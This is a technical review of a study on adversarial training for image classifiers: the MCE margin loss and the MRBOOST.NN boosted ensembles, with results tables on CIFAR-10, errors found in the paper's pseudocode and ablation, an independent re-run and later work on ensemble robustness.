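MCE raises robust accuracy by about one percentage point at the best epoch and two to four at the last, so it also reduces robust overfitting somewhat. Zhang and colleagues describe the decrease in clean accuracy as "only a tiny drop". On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at the best epoch fell from 82.06% to 81.13%. Out of 10,000 test images, the network classified 91 more correctly under attack but 93 fewer when there was no attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On the other two data sets, clean accuracy rose or barely changed.

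The second set of tests used WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10, and added AutoAttack. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and with MCE:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.31 / 85.56 | 54.12 / 55.40 | 50.13 / 52.07 | 1.94 |
| TRADES | 83.25 / 84.76 | 54.97 / 56.23 | 51.92 / 52.40 | 0.48 |
| MART | 83.12 / 83.65 | 55.75 / 56.31 | 50.85 / 52.81 | 1.96 |
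| AWP | 85.32 / 84.97 | 57.37 / 58.40 | 53.67 / 54.69 | 1.02 |
| GAIR | 83.91 / 84.55 | 58.99 / 61.79 | 44.04 / 44.22 | 0.18 |

These are the best evidence for MCE, because a loss that changes the logits can also make PGD a worse test of robustness. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of PGD's overestimation of robustness to rounding errors in the gradient of CE. The size of these errors depends on the gap between the two largest logits.

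A weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 with losses meant to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. One version scored 49.26% against a PGD attack that maximises CE, but 0.13% against AutoAttack. A more elaborate method, DyART, scored 33.52% and 33.24% against the same attacks. They didn't use ordinary adversarial training for these networks, so MCE is unlikely to fail as badly, but a gain under PGD alone is still weak evidence that it makes a network more robust.

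For AT, MART and AWP, MCE's gain under AutoAttack is at least as large as its gain under PGD-20, or at most 0.01 points smaller, so the gain can't be explained by MCE making PGD less effective. For TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack is less than half the gain under PGD-20. GAIR gains 2.80 points under PGD-20 and almost nothing under AutoAttack. Even without MCE, GAIR's accuracy is about 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that obfuscated gradients, which weaken attacks like PGD, could be part of the reason.

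### Errors in the paper's account

The paper's pseudocode for the loss doesn't match its formula. The formula sums the second term over the wrong classes and divides by $K-1$. The pseudocode sets the true class's entry to zero, takes the mean over all $K$ entries and then also divides by $K-1$. This makes the second term ten times too small on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times too small on CIFAR-100. If the experiments used this code, it's hard to see how such a small term could have produced the gain on CIFAR-100. The paper doesn't report which weight the experiments used.

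The ablation, a test that swaps out parts of the method, has a stranger problem. These are its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLER.ALL (all wrong classes) | 82.06 | 50.95 |
| SAMPLER.RND (one random wrong class) | 82.24 | 50.77 |
| SAMPLER.MAX (the worst wrong class) | 68.86 | 44.54 |
| AT with the loss doubled | 81.62 | 50.87 |

The first row should be AT + MCE, but it has the same numbers as plain AT in the main results. Probably someone copied the wrong row and the right numbers are 81.13 and 51.86. If the printed numbers are correct, MCE has no effect.

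That correction matters for the second row. For a given perturbation, the loss for a random wrong class equals averaged MCE in expectation, so SAMPLER.RND differs from SAMPLER.ALL mainly in its attack and in having more noise. Yet it does no better than plain AT, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the new training attack rather than the new loss. This is only one run, but training with each change separately would have been an easy check.

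The check for a misleading defence has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues attacked the AT + MCE network with a version of PGD-20 that maximises MCE, and reported that accuracy rose from 50.95% to 51.19%. But 50.95% is the figure for plain AT. If the starting point should have been 51.86%, the new attack lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, which is most of the apparent 0.91-point gain over plain AT. Plain AT might lose as much under the same attack, so this doesn't refute the gain, but the check doesn't show that the gain is real.

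In the conference proceedings, Zhang and colleagues repeat the pseudocode, the suspicious row and the 50.95%. They leave out the preprint's poor result for SAMPLER.MAX, 44.54%, and write that SAMPLER.MAX is computationally expensive but "achieves good robustness", which contradicts that result. The proceedings version improves the theory by limiting the convergence theorem to finite sets of perturbations and stating that the analysis doesn't extend to a continuum, which removes the errors in the preprint's theorem.

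Neither version reports repeated runs, but the detailed boosting results effectively contain some. The first round of boosting trains one network, with CE for RobBoost and MCE for MRBOOST.NN. The options that separate the variants have no effect until the second round, so the first-round networks for each method are repeats of the same training. On CIFAR-10, the four CE networks score between 50.95% and 51.05%, and the four MCE networks between 51.68% and 51.92%. With the one network of each kind from the main results included, the averages are 50.99% and 51.82%. Every MCE network beats every CE network, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain under PGD-20. The AutoAttack results include no comparable repeats.

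### Later work on losses for adversarial training

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own models with MCE. This suggests that they had confidence in the loss, but a test of MCE would need the same networks trained with CE as well.

Zhang and colleagues did not report measuring margins, which would test more directly whether their loss increases them. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) measured them for a rival loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Averaged over the data, that loss increased logit margins more than CE did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Larger logit margins are still indirect evidence of robustness, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any of its answers.

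Researchers still add new terms to the same few training methods. *D2R* (2025) combines KL divergence with squared error, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds two losses to AT, TRADES or MART. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to design adversarial training methods, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used the logit margin explicitly. It put the margin into the attack and gave more weight to pictures with small margins.

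Extra training data can matter more than the choice of loss. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 55.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 additional images and 61.32% with 200,000, using the same method and a network of similar size to WideResNet-34-10. This gain of almost six points is about three times the largest gain from MCE.

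## Do boosted ensembles of networks beat one large network?

MRBOOST, the theoretical algorithm, needs the best classifier in a whole family and a weight for every possible perturbation. Nobody can compute either for neural networks. MRBOOST.NN, the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, replaces both with a form of adversarial training. It builds the ensemble one network at a time:

1. Copy the previous network's weights into the new one. (The first network starts from random weights.)
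2. Take a random batch of training pictures. For each picture, run a ten-step PGD attack on the combined logits of all networks so far, including the new one. The attack looks for the perturbation with the highest MCE loss, averaged over the wrong classes.
3. Change the new network's weights by one gradient step to lower its own MCE loss on the altered pictures. Leave the older networks as they are.
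4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 epochs, then start the next network.

The finished ensemble averages the networks' logits and picks the class with the highest average. With only one network, the procedure is the same as AT with MCE.

### What the practical version changes

MRBOOST spreads its weight over many perturbations of each picture, which Zhang and colleagues say plays a key role in convergence. MRBOOST.NN trains on only the worst perturbation PGD finds. This may do less harm than it seems, because the worst perturbation changes as the new network learns, so the network is trained on many different ones over 100 epochs.

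MRBOOST.NN also samples training images uniformly, without favouring those the ensemble handles badly. The older networks' weaknesses therefore affect the new network's training only through the perturbations.

In MRBOOST, the weights used to train a new classifier depend only on the earlier classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable when the attack also targeted the new network. This change also avoids a flaw in Pinot and colleagues' method, whose second network never trained against attacks on itself.

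The last change is from votes to averaged logits. In a vote, every network has the same influence, but in an average of logits a network that is confidently wrong can outweigh one that is narrowly right. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Dbouk and Shanbhag, gives an example with two classifiers and two points on a plane, both of which belong to class 1. The classifiers give class 1 the logits $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and they give class 2 the same numbers with the sign reversed. The logits for class 1 are:

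| Point | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −1 |

A positive number means a correct answer. Each classifier gets one point right, and still does if an attacker moves the point by less than about 0.71. The average gets both points wrong even without an attack. A classifier drawn at random would be right half the time, and Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a random draw is never less robust than the worst classifier in the ensemble. They add that averaging lacks this guarantee but is not inherently more vulnerable.

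With this many changes, Theorem 4 would not apply to MRBOOST.NN even if its proof were sound for a continuum of perturbations, so the evidence for the method is its test results.

### The original comparison

Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of up to five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD-20. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, with every new network starting from the previous one:

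| Networks | RobBoost | MRBOOST.NN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.18 / 50.97 | 81.34 / 51.92 |
| 2 | 85.60 / 50.13 | 84.97 / 52.97 |
| 3 | 84.59 / 51.77 | 85.28 / 53.62 |
| 4 | 84.21 / 52.79 | 85.99 / 54.26 |
| 5 | 82.78 / 53.28 | 86.16 / 54.42 |

Going from one network to five raises MRBOOST.NN's robust accuracy by 2.5 points and its clean accuracy by 4.8 points, whereas most methods for raising robust accuracy lower clean accuracy. The fifth network adds only 0.16 points of robust accuracy.

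Zhang and colleagues also trained two large models from start to finish. Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly, with 55.9 million weights in total, reached 82.61% clean accuracy and 51.73% robust accuracy (accuracy under attack). A ResNet-152, a much deeper network with 58.2 million weights, reached 82.67% and 52.32%. MRBOOST.NN beats both by about 3.5 points in clean accuracy and more than two points in robust accuracy.

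Boosting does not account for all of that lead. The two large models used ordinary AT with the CE loss, while MRBOOST.NN used MCE, which alone adds about 0.8 points to a single ResNet-18 under PGD-20. A fair test would have trained the large models with MCE as well.

The comparison with RobBoost mixes two changes. RobBoost uses CE and computes the new network's loss from the whole ensemble's logits, while MRBOOST.NN uses MCE and the new network's logits alone. The appendix separates these, with five networks in every case:

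| Logits used for the new network's loss | RobBoost (CE) | MRBOOST.NN (MCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ensemble | 82.78 / 53.28 | 84.62 / 54.00 |
| New network only | 85.81 / 52.52 | 86.16 / 54.42 |

When both methods use the whole ensemble's logits, MRBOOST.NN leads by 0.72 points under attack. It already led by 0.71 points after one network, so the boosting rounds added almost nothing to MCE's initial lead. When both use the new network's logits, the lead grows from 0.88 points to 1.90. RobBoost's clean accuracy rises by three points when it uses the new network's logits, which accounts for most of MRBOOST.NN's advantage on unaltered images.

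The two frameworks differ in theory because RobBoost needs individually robust classifiers, but that difference has no visible effect here. In practice, both methods train against the worst perturbation of the current ensemble. Zhang and colleagues also gave RobBoost's networks equal weight, although the original method learns each network's weight.

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their single networks but tested the ensembles only with PGD-20. For single networks, MCE's gains with TRADES and GAIR shrank sharply under AutoAttack, so the ensembles' gains might shrink too. The paper also doesn't compare the boosted ensembles with an average of five separately trained networks. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from boosting and how much from having five networks.

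### Training cost

Each step of the attack passes through every network in the ensemble, so attacking $t$ networks takes about $t$ times as much compute as attacking one. Five rounds therefore take about as much compute as $1+2+3+4+5=15$ single-network training runs, or closer to 14 if we allow for the weight updates, which involve only the new network. Training five networks jointly takes about as much as 5 runs.

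At 72 seconds per epoch, training one ResNet-18 for 100 epochs takes two hours. By this estimate, MRBOOST.NN needs about 28 hours and joint training about 10. Zhang and colleagues write that the running time grows linearly with the number of networks, but this claim doesn't match their pseudocode. They cite earlier work to argue that longer training would not have helped the large models.

### An independent re-run

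Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the published MRBOOST.NN code on three network designs and tested the trained models with their ARC attack. They trained every network, including the single ones, with the MCE loss, so any gain from adding networks can't come from the loss.

The main result held up. Averaging four networks instead of using one raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.99% to 46.34% for the small ResNet-20, from 46.22% to 49.36% for MobileNetV1 (designed for phones), and from 48.7% to 52.15% for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figures for three and four networks are identical in both clean and robust accuracy, so one pair may be a copying error. The gains are slightly larger than in the original experiment and appear under a different attack, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of PGD-20.

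The individual networks got weaker as more were added, though. Attacked separately, the four ResNet-18 networks scored 48.72%, 47.56%, 45.72% and 43.38%, and the fifth MobileNetV1 network fell to 33.40%. This makes sense because each new network trains on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble, so it trains less on those that would most reduce its own accuracy.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared MRBOOST.NN's networks with networks that they had adversarially trained independently. They did this only for randomized ensembles, which draw one member for each prediction. The table adds the average of the members' separate scores:

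| Networks (CIFAR-10) | Average member, robust (%) | Random draw, robust (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, independent | 42.08 | 45.77 | 3.69 |
| ResNet-20, MRBOOST.NN | 39.60 | 46.66 | 7.06 |
| MobileNetV1, independent | 46.38 | 49.57 | 3.19 |
| MobileNetV1, MRBOOST.NN | 41.11 | 48.05 | 6.94 |
| ResNet-18, independent | 48.62 | 51.43 | 2.81 |
| ResNet-18, MRBOOST.NN | 46.35 | 51.82 | 5.47 |

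The gain in the last column measures how far the members fail on different perturbations. It would be zero if one perturbation always fooled all of them. Boosting roughly doubles the gain, so MRBOOST.NN produces networks that complement each other. But its members are individually weaker, and for ResNet-18 the two effects nearly cancel. For MobileNetV1 the independent networks do better. Choosing the best probabilities for drawing each network raised MRBOOST.NN to 48.91%, still below 49.57%, and gave the fifth network zero probability.

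On CIFAR-100, with the best odds, MRBOOST.NN's networks beat the independent ones for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 but lost for ResNet-18, where they scored 25.65% against 26.73%. The test isn't quite fair to MRBOOST.NN, which trains its networks to be averaged, but it does show that independent training already gives much of the benefit of an ensemble. This paper, too, omits the obvious comparison, which is to average the logits of independently trained networks.

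The boosted networks still share most of their weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a limit on how well an ensemble can do by picking one member at random, given the members' individual scores. For the four boosted ResNet-18 networks, the limit is about 86% robust accuracy, which would require that no perturbation fooled two of them at once, but the actual figure is 51.82%.

Their method, BARRE, trains an ensemble from which one network is drawn at random to make each prediction. Like MRBOOST.NN, it starts each network from the previous one's weights, attacks the whole ensemble and updates only the new network. The attack averages the networks' predicted probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues had done to break Pinot and colleagues' defence. Every ten epochs, BARRE also recalculates the probability of drawing each network.

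With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached 52.13% robust accuracy, almost matching MRBOOST.NN's 52.15%, while running one network per picture instead of four. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 83.54% against 85.07%. BARRE also had the highest robust accuracy of the randomized ensembles for all three designs on both data sets, though sometimes by less than 0.1 points.

Surprisingly, training BARRE with the stronger ARC attack made an ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks much more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that what a network learns from ARC's perturbations doesn't carry over to new images.

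### Which large network?

Dbouk and Shanbhag argue that a single larger network, adversarially trained, can match MRBOOST.NN's robustness with the same computation per image. They think this makes boosting obsolete for anyone who wants a classifier to be both robust and efficient. This seems to directly contradict the original paper, which reports that boosting beats large models.

Zhang and colleagues tried two designs with roughly equal numbers of weights. Their "wider model" was five ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained jointly, not a network with wider layers, and their deeper model had 152 layers. A different design with 56 million weights might do better.

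Their own single-network experiments include a better candidate. WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million weights, fewer than the ensemble, though it does more arithmetic per picture. Here are its scores beside those of the five boosted networks:

| Model (CIFAR-10) | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks, MRBOOST.NN | 86.16 | 54.42 |
| One WideResNet-34-10, AT | 86.31 | 54.12 |
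| One WideResNet-34-10, AT + MCE | 85.56 | 55.40 |

With plain AT, the single network performs about as well as the ensemble. With MCE, it is about one point better under attack and 0.6 points worse without an attack. It also needs only one training run, although that run is longer than a ResNet-18's. Zhang and colleagues don't put these results side by side, and their statement that boosting outperforms large models trained end to end is too broad, though it holds for the two large models in the boosting experiment.

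Someone who has a small network and can't fit a larger one into memory for training might still prefer to add more small ones. Two groups have now measured how much MRBOOST.NN improves on its base network.

### Robust accuracy and ensembles since then

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen well above these figures. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack with the same limit of 8/255 on 20 published models, using 1,000 test images. The two best models scored 67.8%. The 20 models were only a selection, so others may score higher.

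A single ResNet-18 in their list scored 57.6% against AutoAttack, while five boosted ResNet-18 networks scored 54.42% against PGD-20, a weaker attack. With 1,000 pictures the margin of error is about three points, so the lead is uncertain, but the single network does at least about as well as the five. Better training recipes and additional training pictures probably explain most of the change. The ensemble was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, and a boosted ensemble might benefit from the same improvements.

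Scionis and colleagues also question rankings that rest on one perturbation size. They combined many attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation to measure how each model's accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. Some models swapped ranks as the perturbation size increased, and models that ranked high for one kind of perturbation often ranked low for another. The ResNet-18 that scored 57.6% came ninth on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change every colour value slightly, but 19th when they could change a few values by any amount. Zhang and colleagues tested their ensembles at only one size and for one kind of perturbation.

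In the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) writes that the 2022 margin-boosting method did not do better than two earlier methods, DVERGE and TRS, which both aim to stop a perturbation made for one ensemble member from fooling the others. This is weak evidence against MRBOOST.NN, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny gives no figures with the remark and Zhang and colleagues tested neither method in their experiments.

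The thesis is more useful on the trade-off that the re-run exposed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that limiting how fast each network's output can change with its input made the networks more robust individually, but also made perturbations transfer more easily between them, which reduced the benefit of combining them. The thesis proposes LOTOS, a training method that pushes matching layers of different networks to respond to different directions in their inputs. Boosting instead combines networks that are individually weaker but share fewer weaknesses.

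Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, study certified defences, which aim to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer. They write that ensembles have improved robustness but that certified accuracy still falls steeply as the allowed perturbation grows. Their method trains each ensemble member with a different amount of random noise. One of its two voting rules takes the geometric median of the members' probabilities, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This prevents a few extreme outputs from dominating the result, as they can when an ensemble averages logits.
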